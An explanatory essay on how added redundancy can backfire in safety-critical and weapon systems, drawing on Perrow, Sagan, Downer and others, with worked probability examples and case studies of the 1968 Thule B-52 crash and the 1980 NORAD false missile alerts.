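# How added redundancy can raise accident risk in weapon systems

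## What redundancy is and how it can backfire

Redundancy in engineering means having more than one component, sensor, person or check able to do the same job, so that one can fail without the system failing. The safety of airliners, bridges and power plants depends on it, though in ordinary speech the word suggests waste. Armed forces use redundancy at every scale, from two capacitors on a circuit board to whole missiles. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) gives the American nuclear arsenal as an example. The United States divides its warheads among bombers, land-based missiles and submarines so that an enemy who could counter one would still face the others.

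Backups also guard against accidents. A second sensor can contradict a faulty one, and a second officer can refuse an order that should not have been sent. Since the 1980s, however, nuclear safety researchers have argued that such backups can make accidents more likely. The American sociologist Charles Perrow began the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied it to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents in the American arsenal. Both accept that backups can be useful, but they argue that a backup also introduces new failures, which the usual reliability calculation leaves out.

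### Backups, votes and successive checks

The simplest arrangement is a parallel backup, in which any one of several elements is enough. The elements may all run at once, like the four engines of a Boeing 747, a plane that can fly fairly safely on one. Or a spare may sit idle until the main element fails, like an emergency generator. An idle spare needs a device or person to notice the failure and switch it on.

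Voting deals with a harder problem, a machine that keeps running but gives wrong answers. John von Neumann, a mathematician who was trying to build computers out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, took up this problem in lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952). He treated error as being as important to a machine's design as its intended logic, and proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how aviation regulators use redundancy, calls the idea radical because it meant that a system could be more reliable than its own parts.

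Suppose three machines decide by majority vote, and each is independently wrong once in a hundred times. The majority is wrong only when at least two machines are wrong together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. That is less than a thirtieth of the error rate of one machine. Voting gives no benefit if each machine is wrong half the time, and if each is wrong more often than that, the majority is wrong more often than a single machine.

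Lecture slides by Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise von Neumann's result as showing that enough redundancy can reduce the chance of error to zero. But the elements that carry out the voting can err too, so they must be fairly reliable to begin with. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of the theory of nerve networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

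Redundancy can also take the form of successive checks, as when an inspector examines a part, a supervisor examines it again, and a final test follows. If each step misses one fault in ten, independently of the others, the three together miss one in a thousand. Safety engineers often use the term "layered safeguards" for a series of technical or human barriers, each meant to stop what the others let through.

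### Why independence matters

These calculations all assume that the elements are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. Downer gives the standard example of an element that fails with probability 0.0001 over some period. If the designer adds an independent twin, the pair fails with probability 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001. This cuts the calculated failure rate by a factor of 10,000 without any new tests.

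Redundancy is very useful to regulators because it offers a way to prove reliability as well as increase it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Testing one unit for that long would take about 114,000 years. Engineers can instead establish a modest failure rate for each redundant unit in the laboratory, then multiply the rates to reach the required figure. Downer mainly criticizes this proof, because it depends on the assumption that the units fail independently, which nobody can test to the same precision.

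Even a small share of failures with a common cause makes redundancy much less reliable than that assumption implies. If a unit fails once in 1,000 uses, two independent units fail together once in a million uses. But if a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that strikes both, such as a power surge or a fault in shared software, that cause alone makes both fail about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. A third unit exposed to the same cause barely helps, since the power surge disables all three. Even if only one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, the pair would fail about eleven times as often as two independent units.

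Such causes are easy to overlook until they produce a failure. In June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and the ash shut down all four engines within minutes of one another. They restarted only after the aircraft had descended below the cloud. According to Downer, the industry had thought a quadruple failure so improbable that it taught pilots to interpret signs of one as an instrument fault.

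Testing redundant units together as one system and counting how often they fail at the same moment would again take millennia at the low failure rates that regulators demand.

### Misses and false alarms

A warning sensor or a weapon can err in two opposite ways. It can fail to act on a real threat (a miss) or act on a threat that does not exist (a false alarm). Whether a second sensor makes the system safer depends on which error matters more and on the rule that combines the sensors' reports.

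Suppose several sensors each miss 10% of real threats and raise a false alarm in 1% of checks when no threat is present, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Threats missed | False alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 quiet checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| Either of two sensors | 1% | 1.99% | 199 |
| Both of two sensors | 19% | 0.01% | 1 |
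| Two of three sensors | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3 |

With the "either" rule, the second sensor cuts misses to a tenth and almost doubles the false alarms. With the "both" rule, the same hardware nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost one real threat in five. The number of sensors alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is more or less likely to fire by mistake. Two-of-three voting is attractive because it produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single sensor, but it needs a third sensor and relies more heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from something that fooled every sensor at once, the false alarm rate would rise from 0.01% to about 0.11% for "both" and from 0.03% to about 0.12% for two of three.

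The last column matters for any system that watches for something rare. A missile-warning radar makes an enormous number of checks for every real attack, if one ever comes, so nearly all the alarms its operators see can be false even when the false alarm rate is small.

The "both" rule applies when people must agree before anything happens. The early Soviet army attached political commissars to its commanders, and an order was valid only if both the officer and the commissar signed it. Blanken and Lepore treat this as redundancy against disloyalty. It also reduced the professional soldier's freedom to act, and the Soviet leadership never resolved the conflict between ensuring loyalty and allowing that freedom during the Second World War. American nuclear forces faced a similar pair of demands in the Cold War. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with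 nuclear weapons*, Sagan describes these as always being effective and never permitting unauthorised use.

### An aircraft with too many engines

Perrow himself once wrote that two engines are better than one and four better than two. Downer describes a hypothetical aircraft for which this is false, even though its engines fail independently of one another. The aircraft can fly on a single engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft.

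The aircraft is lost if any engine explodes or if every engine stops. On each flight, an engine explodes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and stops quietly with probability 0.09. With *n* engines, the chance that none explodes is 0.99ⁿ and the chance that all stop quietly is 0.09ⁿ, so the chance of loss is 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ. Downer says only that four engines are riskier than two; these figures are calculated from the formula.

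| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop quietly | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

The second engine is a great improvement. After that, all the engines are so unlikely to fail quietly that adding more helps little, while each new engine still adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of blowing up. The risk in the explosion column grows exactly as false alarms do under the "either" rule, because one bad element is enough to cause an explosion or a false alarm.

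The best number of engines depends on what share of failures are explosions and what share are engines that just stop. If only one failure in a hundred were an explosion, three engines would be marginally the safest choice, with a loss on 0.40% of flights, against 1.18% with two engines and 0.41% with four. Downer reports that Boeing has made the same type of argument about a real aircraft, with very different probabilities, claiming that the 777 is safer with two engines because fewer engines mean fewer chances of a catastrophic engine failure. Boeing had an interest in saying so because it was selling a twin-engined aircraft, but the logic is sound wherever an added part can do harm as well as stop working.

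### Five ways in which redundancy backfires

Perrow's wider theory, normal accident theory, holds that small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident, however hard everyone tries, in systems that meet two conditions. The parts affect one another in ways that designers cannot foresee (interactive complexity), and one failure follows another with little time or slack for recovery (tight coupling). Backups can add to the risk because, as *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises the argument, safety additions in such systems increase the complexity that caused the trouble. Sagan later added psychological causes in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. Between them, Perrow and Sagan describe five mechanisms: added complexity, hidden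 failures, common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Complexity grows faster than the number of parts. Four parts can interact in six pairs and eight parts in twenty-eight, and some interactions involve more than two parts. Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups had made it mysterious even to its designers. Mary Kaldor, a scholar of the arms industry, held that Soviet technology was often more reliable than Western technology because it was simpler.

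Backups also need managing. When an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor has to detect the failure, cut the fuel, adjust the rudder and make up the missing thrust. That supervisor can fail, or act when nothing is wrong. It must be at least as reliable as the most critical thing it manages, but engineers cannot achieve that just by duplicating it, because something would then have to choose between the duplicates, a problem Downer calls an infinite regress. In the voting example above, three machines with a 1% error rate produced a wrong majority 0.03% of the time. If the vote counter errs 0.1% of the time, the whole system errs about 0.13% of the time, mostly because of the counter.

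Having a person manage the redundancy does not remove the risk. In 1989, after one engine of a British Midland 737 failed, the pilot mistakenly shut down the other, which still worked, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. According to Downer's summary, Sagan's research on the American missile-warning system found that false indications from safety devices and backups nearly started a nuclear war. The mechanism is plausible and well illustrated by these cases, but nobody has a general measure of how much danger a given amount of complexity adds, so an engineer cannot put it into the calculation as a number.

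Redundancy can hide failures because the system keeps working when one part breaks. If one of two parts fails and the other takes over, operators may believe for months that they still have two working parts. A spare can also break while idle or be faulty from the day it is installed. In 1995 the FAA criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control for this reason. The control relied mostly on one sliding valve, and the second, held in reserve, was used so seldom that it could fail without anyone knowing and leave the aircraft one failure from disaster for long periods.

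Regular inspection is the remedy for hidden failure. Suppose a spare breaks without anyone noticing about once in ten years. If mechanics test it once a year, it will be broken about 5% of the time on average when someone needs it. If they test it monthly, that falls to about 0.4%. Hidden failure is thus the easiest of the five mechanisms to control, at least for hardware. Human errors can also stay hidden, and no one can schedule a monthly test for every operator's misunderstanding of an emergency procedure.

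A common-mode failure is one cause that disables or misleads several redundant elements at once, as the ash cloud did. The cause may be a design flaw that the elements share. The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996, after its guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The identical backup computer shut down on the same number within milliseconds of the main one. The cause may also be the violent failure of a neighbouring part. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. Human error can also be the cause. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without their sealing rings.

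Engineers often build redundant elements differently so that they fail in different circumstances, an approach called diversity. Aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, by radar and by satellite. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on the two engines. In experiments that Downer cites, diverse designs failed together less often than identical ones, but more often than they would if their failures were independent. Researchers have found the same pattern in separately written computer programs. Designers who have the same training and specification tend to make the same assumptions about normal conditions. For example, engines built to survive a four-pound bird are all at risk from a twenty-pound swan, even if their designs differ.

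Adding people creates a further problem that machines don't have, which is that each person may do less because others share the same duty. Sagan called this social shirking, and psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility. Don Norman, a design researcher, gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, and more than 100 people had taken part in reviews that missed the mistake. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but a single failure cannot show whether ten careful reviewers would have caught it.

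Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second inspector. Suppose one inspector working alone finds 90% of faults. If two inspectors each slacken to 60%, and overlook faults independently, they find only 84% between them. If each still finds 70%, they find 91%. The break-even point is about 68%, so each inspector must become roughly a quarter less effective before the pair does worse than one inspector alone. Milder shirking wastes money but does not make the system less safe than it was with one inspector. Evidence of severe shirking, or of shirking combined with a shared blind spot, is therefore needed to show that more checkers make a system less safe.

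Overcompensation means taking more risk, or relaxing one safeguard, because people trust another to protect them. Its best-known case is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986. NASA knew that flights damaged the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets, but each ring had a second one behind it, and no flight had yet breached both. Leveson and colleagues write that confidence in the second ring helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. The first ring then failed, which led its backup to fail too. The accident involved both overcompensation and a shared cause of failure, since the launch exposed both rings to the cold.

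Perrow suggested that such cases reflect a general tendency to grow used to a certain level of risk and to respond to a safer device by taking greater risks elsewhere. If a new landing aid halves the danger of each landing in fog, but a commander then permits three times as many such landings, accidents rise by half. It is more likely that people give back part of the safety gain than that they always give back all of it. If they always gave back all of it, every safety device would be pointless, and the long decline in airline accidents suggests otherwise. Even a partial response can be fatal when people rely on a safeguard that is weaker than they think.

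Norman also warns that each added safeguard gives workers another reason to bypass safeguards, even if they are neither lazy nor overconfident. Safeguards slow down work, and the most dedicated workers prop open the locked door or write the long password on a note to get the job done.

There is little evidence on how the mechanisms interact. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses about common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation. Such a simulation shows that a mechanism can make redundancy backfire under stated assumptions, but not how often real forces meet those assumptions.

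### The case for redundancy

Martin Landau, a political scientist at Berkeley, defended duplication and overlap in government in a 1969 article, when most reformers saw them only as waste. Much like Perrow, he started from the premise that every organisation makes mistakes, but he drew the opposite lesson. In *The arrogance of optimism* (1988), Landau and Chisholm argue that an organisation running with the fewest possible people, machines and stocks has removed its own protection, so the failure of one part can endanger the whole. They cite the car maker Chrysler, which abolished its inventory of parts for efficiency. Soon afterwards, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because there were no parts in store.

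Landau and Chisholm's main example is NASA. During the Apollo programme in the 1960s, the agency developed alternative designs in parallel, backed up every critical component, and had a unit outside the chain of command review each launch decision. For the Shuttle, it adopted what its own officials called success-oriented management. It cut testing, dropped parallel development and built no spare parts for the engines. Landau and Chisholm blame this change for the loss of Challenger, and they doubt that the missing checks could have cost as much as the accident, which they put at 3.2 billion dollars. The comparison is imperfect because the two programmes also differed in money and political backing, and because a fire on the ground killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, as Landau and Chisholm acknowledge.

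Both camps therefore cite Challenger, one as a case of too much trust in redundancy and the other as a case of too little redundancy. The two readings are compatible, because the duplicate O-rings sat in the same joint and were exposed to the same cold, while the reviews and tests that NASA had cut were different kinds of checks, carried out by other people, and might have revealed the weakness in the rings. Landau and Chisholm recommend that independent experts first search for the faults that could destroy a programme, and that managers add redundancy at those points rather than everywhere.

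High reliability theorists go further than Landau by claiming to have watched redundancy succeed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents, including air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. They concluded that well-run organisations can operate hazardous systems safely, partly through redundancy. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, while the officer in charge of flight operations watches them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing.

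Leveson and colleagues observe that Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and commercial aircraft had a remarkably low accident rate. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems complex because they had accidents. Leveson and colleagues add that the near-accidents Sagan described can support either theory, because they may show how lucky the United States was or how well its defences held.

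Critics also fault high reliability theory for crediting the habits of organisations with good records without checking whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather. A sailor's power to stop a landing works there because an aircraft that goes round again over an empty sea is almost always safe. At a busy airport, the same manoeuvre has brought aircraft close to collision. A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it has no such safe option either, since holding fire may be fatal.

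Leveson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a difference in examples. Redundancy protects well against random failures of single components in loosely coupled systems, such as a peacetime flight deck, but does little against errors in the design of the whole system. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. The landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software interpreted it as a touchdown and shut off the engines. A spare set of legs giving the same signal would not have prevented the crash. For dangers like this, Leveson and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or fit interlocks, which physically block an unsafe sequence of actions. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive approaches to safety. That seems too harsh for airliners, which depend on redundancy for nearly every critical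 function, but it is a fair warning against proposing a backup before asking what went wrong.

Blanken and Lepore analyse military redundancy in economic terms, first distinguishing kinds of duplication that critics lump together. Some duplication adds capacity, as when the United States went from five armoured divisions to sixteen in the Second World War and used them all. Redundancy in the strict sense exists when a commander needs only one unit to succeed. The units may be identical or different, as with bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. They readily condemn some redundancy, such as the US Air Force and Army's development of two medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, in the 1950s. A general described the missiles as about as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet, and Blanken and Lepore attribute the duplication to the services' desire for larger budgets.

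Their rule for the rest compares a second unit's expected benefit with its cost. Suppose a task is worth *V*, and each unit costs *C* and succeeds independently with probability *p*. One unit yields *pV* − *C* on average. At least one of two succeeds with probability (2 − *p*)*p*, so two units yield (2 − *p*)*pV* − 2*C* on average. The second is worth adding when (1 − *p*)*pV* exceeds *C*. If the task is worth 100 and each unit works 80% of the time, the second adds 16 in expected value, so a commander should buy it if it costs less than 16.

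Redundancy helps even more when the second unit works whenever the first fails. The task then always succeeds (this is possible only if each unit works at least half the time), and the second unit is worth buying if (1 − *p*)*V* exceeds *C*, which in the example means any price below 20. Real forces come close to this when their weapons have different weaknesses. In Iraq in 2003, bad weather kept ground-attack aircraft from striking enemy armour, but American tanks survived and fought without them. A second unit that always failed along with the first would not improve the chance of success, so it would not be worth buying at any price.

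Redundancy can have benefits unrelated to failure rates. For example, having two weapons laboratories let US officials compare them even when the officials could not judge the physics. According to the physicist Edward Teller, scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory said that nobody could build the small one-megaton warhead the Navy wanted for its Polaris missile. Teller's own laboratory, Livermore, which was a rival of Los Alamos, promised the warhead in five years and delivered it.

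For a weapon that could cause a serious accident, the rule must also include any harm the second unit may do, as in the example of the aircraft with too many engines. Call the expected harm *H*. The second unit is then worth having only when (1 − *p*)*pV* exceeds *C* + *H*. Suppose the task is still worth 100 and the success rate is still 80%, the unit costs 10, and an accident causes a loss of 1,000. If the second unit adds a 1% chance of such an accident, *H* is 10, and the total of 20 exceeds the gain of 16. If it adds a 0.5% chance, the total is 15 and the unit is just worth having. The decision depends on a difference of half a percentage point in accident risk, which is probably too small for any armed force to measure in a new weapon before using it.

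## Backups in nuclear warning at Thule in 1968 and NORAD in 1980

A missile-warning system has to report an attack within minutes, even if the attack hits the warning system first. During the Cold War the United States tried to ensure this by adding more kinds of sensor, more lines to more command posts, and test signals to show that the lines still worked. Some of these additions caused new problems. In January 1968 a nuclear-armed bomber serving as a backup to an early-warning radar crashed near it, and twice in June 1980 a signal meant to test the lines turned into a false warning of Soviet attack.

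### The watch over Thule

The radar at Thule Air Base in north-western Greenland was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* traces the system to a 1955 Air Force requirement for three northern sites that could detect and track missiles launched in the Soviet Union. The other two were at Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Thule covered an important route for Soviet missiles, so it was an attractive first target. In a 2009 blog post with the same title as Sagan's article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Geoffrey Forden, an MIT specialist in missile and space systems, describes the worry that a Soviet submarine might destroy the station with a short-range missile. The United States did not yet have satellites that could detect nuclear explosions, so its commanders might not have known of the attack until warheads exploded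 over American cities.

Silence from Thule was therefore alarming, but it could result from either a broken cable or a destroyed station. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, needed a way to tell which had happened.

The United States first backed up the Thule radar station with a B-52 bomber. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004) explains that the country kept up to 12 nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Another bomber circled directly above Thule, on a mission called Hard Head, to keep the base and its radar constantly in sight. If the station stopped reporting, headquarters could radio the crew and ask them to check on it.

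The Air Force also had a bomb alarm, a network of light sensors built by the Western Union telegraph company. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, the sensors stood on buildings and telephone poles and responded only to the flash of a nuclear explosion, not to lightning, sunlight or electrical surges. A sensor would send its signal in the moment before the blast destroyed it. According to Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms*, three sensors surrounded each site, far enough apart for two to survive an explosion that destroyed the third. Each normally sent a steady tone, meaning "green", and after a flash sent two different tones in quick succession, meaning "red". The signals went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that assessed attack warnings.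 According to NORAD's official history, the network became operational on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the Thule and Clear radar sites.

The three channels look like a good example of diversity. One carried radar data, one relied on a crew's eyes and radio, and one reacted to a flash of light. An ordinary technical fault seems unlikely to affect all three.

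The aircraft had also proved useful. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes the night of 24 November 1961, when SAC lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars at the same moment. The telephone and telegraph lines were supposed to be redundant, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC's bomber crews prepared to take off. The B-52 near Thule, a different kind of backup that did not depend on those lines, then radioed the radar station there and resolved the confusion by reporting that nobody had attacked it.

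### If the bomber had hit the station

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard the B-52 monitoring Thule, and the crew bailed out. The plane, which was carrying four thermonuclear bombs, crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion and the radar station was unharmed.

Sagan asks what commanders in the United States would have seen if the accident had gone somewhat differently. The answer below is an inference from how each channel worked.

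| Event at Thule | Radar link | B-52 | Bomb alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the radar's communications | Silent | Crew reports the base intact | Green, unless the fault also cut its lines |
| Soviet nuclear strike | Silent | Crew reports an explosion, or dies in it | Red |
| Crash seven miles away (what happened) | Working | Lost | No confirmed alarm |
| Crash on the station, no nuclear explosion | Silent | Lost | Green, or dead if the crash cut its lines |
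| Crash on or near the station, with a nuclear explosion | Silent | Lost | Red |

An accidental nuclear explosion would have produced the same three readings as a Soviet strike that also destroyed the aircraft. Even a crash without a nuclear explosion could have silenced both the radar and the B-52, whose crew was there to find out why the radar had gone silent. Forden writes that a crash onto the base might have led the United States to respond to an attack that had not happened.

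The danger was that officers would be too confident in a warning because several channels agreed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the radar link and contact with the aircraft each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and that the chance of a Soviet strike on Thule, which would silence both, is one in a million in any hour. If the channels fail independently, both will also go silent by coincidence in one hour out of a million, so an officer who loses both should think an attack and a coincidence equally likely. If an accident also silences both once in 100,000 hours, harmless double silence becomes eleven times as common. The chance that double silence means an attack then falls to about 8%, but an officer who has never thought of such an accident will still put it at 50%.

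Chance only partly explains why the bomber crashed near Thule. A bomber in trouble over northern Greenland had good reason to head for the runway there, and Kristensen records that nuclear-armed B-52s made several emergency landings at Thule during the 1960s. The most likely response to an emergency on board would therefore bring the bomber closer to the warning site it was backing up.

One weakness in the scenario is that the bomb alarm may have closed before the crash. The Air Force museum says that the network operated from 1961 to 1967. NORAD still listed 99 instrumented areas at the start of 1967, so the network may have shut down only months before the crash, or the museum's dates may be approximate. If the alarm was no longer working, an accidental explosion would have silenced two channels without triggering any signal that a nuclear weapon had gone off. Wentworth repeats a story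 that the alarm was working and that the falling aircraft hit its cable, sending a false report of a nuclear explosion to the United States. The story is second-hand, from a friend who had worked at the base and had since died, and is not enough to establish whether the alarm was working.

The worst case also required either a nuclear explosion, which the bombs' safety features were designed to prevent, or a direct hit on a small target. The rest of the bomb alarm network would have stayed green. One red signal at Thule was consistent with an opening blow against the radar, but each further minute without missiles detected at Clear or Fylingdales, or explosions anywhere else, would have added to the evidence against an attack. When communications went silent in 1961, commanders got bombers ready to take off, a step they could reverse. Sagan's scenario shows that the backup could have falsely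 signaled an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States came close to retaliating.

### What SAC changed after the crash

The day after the accident, SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, says this ended airborne alert and that armed bombers then waited on runways instead. According to Kristensen, however, SAC was still briefing Danish officers about a Thule monitor mission in December 1969, though by then the aircraft carried no nuclear weapons and its route avoided Greenland's airspace.

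If so, the Air Force kept the backup and removed most of the harm it could do. An unarmed aircraft can see whether a radar station is still standing as well as an armed one can. Under Blanken and Lepore's rule, the watch over Thule had a real benefit but an unnecessarily large expected harm, and nearly all of that harm came from combining the watch with the airborne alert.

Politics had as much to do with the change as safety engineering. Denmark, which governed Greenland and had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory, was due to hold an election less than 48 hours after the crash. Kristensen quotes the US Embassy's advice to stress that the bomber had been diverted to Thule and was not on a routine flight there. This became the official account. It concealed that SAC had stationed the aircraft over the radar on purpose, which was the most important fact for anyone studying redundancy.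 In *Limits of safety* (1995), the abstract of a conference talk, Sagan argues that narrow interests within an organisation limit what it learns from accidents. The cover story fits that argument well, although it was meant to protect relations with Denmark rather than the reputation of a backup.

### A test message that could look like an attack

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the American warning system. Satellites detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning rocket motor soon after launch. Ground radars picked up intercontinental missiles several minutes later and tracked them. The military called this arrangement dual phenomenology because the two kinds of sensor detect different physical phenomena. Hart and Goldwater treat it as a critical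 feature of the design.

A false alarm on 5 October 1960, before the satellites existed, shows why it helps to back up a radar with a different kind of sensor. The Thule radar picked up echoes from the rising moon and, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, reported dozens of incoming missiles. A second radar of the same design might have picked up the same echoes, but a satellite designed to detect burning rocket motors would not have.

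Four command posts received the warning data: NORAD's in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado; SAC's in Nebraska; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. NORAD also sent the other three posts its own analysis of submarine attacks, so they could compare two separate displays of the same event.

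NORAD continuously sent a test message over its lines to the other posts, because a broken line might otherwise be discovered only during an attack. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. As long as the zeros arrived, the line was working. This was a sensible way to detect hidden failures, since it tested the exact circuits and format that a real warning would use. It also meant that a warning of nuclear attack differed from a test message by only a few digits.

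In June 1980 a single integrated circuit began to change some of those digits from 0 to 2. It did so at random, in different fields and in messages to different command posts. The chip, which cost 46 cents according to Gulf News, was in a communications multiplexer, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages and sent them out. Four separate analyses later ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause of its failure.

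NORAD's staff could not see this happening because they had no display of what they were sending to the other posts. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, notes that the communications segment had two computers, one handling live data and the other as a backup. But the failure was visible to the people who might have acted on it, not to those who might have switched to the backup.

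### The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. Soon after the first indication, the SAC duty controller ordered all alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed in their aircraft. A little later SAC's display showed Soviet intercontinental missiles, and later still the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

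The Pentagon duty officer called a missile display conference, the lowest of three levels of conference for officers at the command posts to discuss a possible threat. By then, officers at all the posts believed the data were false. He next called a threat assessment conference, the middle level, which brings in senior officers. Hart and Goldwater explain that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the standard steps for such a conference included preparing US Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that no attack was under way.

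This small event illustrates well what Perrow meant by tight coupling. The officer used the conference to calm things down, but the procedure attached to it sent a military command post into the air.

On 6 June NORAD tried to find the fault by running its equipment in the same configuration as three days earlier. At 3:38 p.m. the fault recurred, and displays at SAC and the Pentagon showed incoming intercontinental missiles. SAC's crews started their engines again. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that during the June alerts the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a war, taxied into position but did not take off. After the 6 June alert, NORAD switched to its standby computer.

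NORAD was still testing on its live system because it had nowhere else to test. On 9 November 1979, someone had mistakenly fed data from a simulated attack into the working warning computers, which then showed signs of a mass Soviet raid. The Air Force responded by building a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which GAO says cost 16 million dollars. The centre began operating on 29 September 1980, almost four months after the second June alarm.

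Another famous false alarm, which popular accounts often date to June 1980, seems more likely to have happened in November 1979. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke to a telephone call reporting 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The Arms Control Association dates the call to 3 June 1980, but the National Security Archive dates it to 9 November 1979. The Arms Control Association attributes the alarm to software that simulated an attack, which caused the November alarm but not the June ones.

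### Why officers rejected the alarms

Air Force personnel told the Senate inquiry that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the June data were wrong. The posts concluded this because the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the indications did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed widely from post to post.

Engineers had designed only the first of these as a safeguard. The other two depended on how the chip happened to fail. If the chip had written the same believable number into the same field at every command post, all the officers' screens would have shown a coherent attack, and only the lack of detections from the sensors would have contradicted it.

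The November 1979 alarm came close to this harder test, since the data came from a realistic exercise, and its effects were larger. Gulf News reports that ten fighters took off from three bases and that missile bases went on a low-level alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews on the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs to prepare for a launch. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers then reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with radars around the country within minutes. Neither showed an attack, so the physically different sensors revealed that the alarm was false even though the exercise data looked plausible.

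That is strong evidence for redundancy, though the benefit depended on having separate data routes as well as separate sensors. A satellite and a radar may detect different phenomena, but if one computer combines and transmits their data, a fault in that computer can distort both. In June 1980 SAC could see the error because it received the satellite and submarine-warning data without going through NORAD's equipment. If SAC's display had received data only from NORAD, its officers would have had to rely on a telephone call.

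The sensors did not prevent the first military reaction. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack, so crews started their engines while others were still checking the warning. Hart and Goldwater defend the order because submarine-launched missiles could arrive quickly and destroy bombers on the ground. Starting the engines was a minor step that crews could reverse. For that step, SAC accepted more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack.

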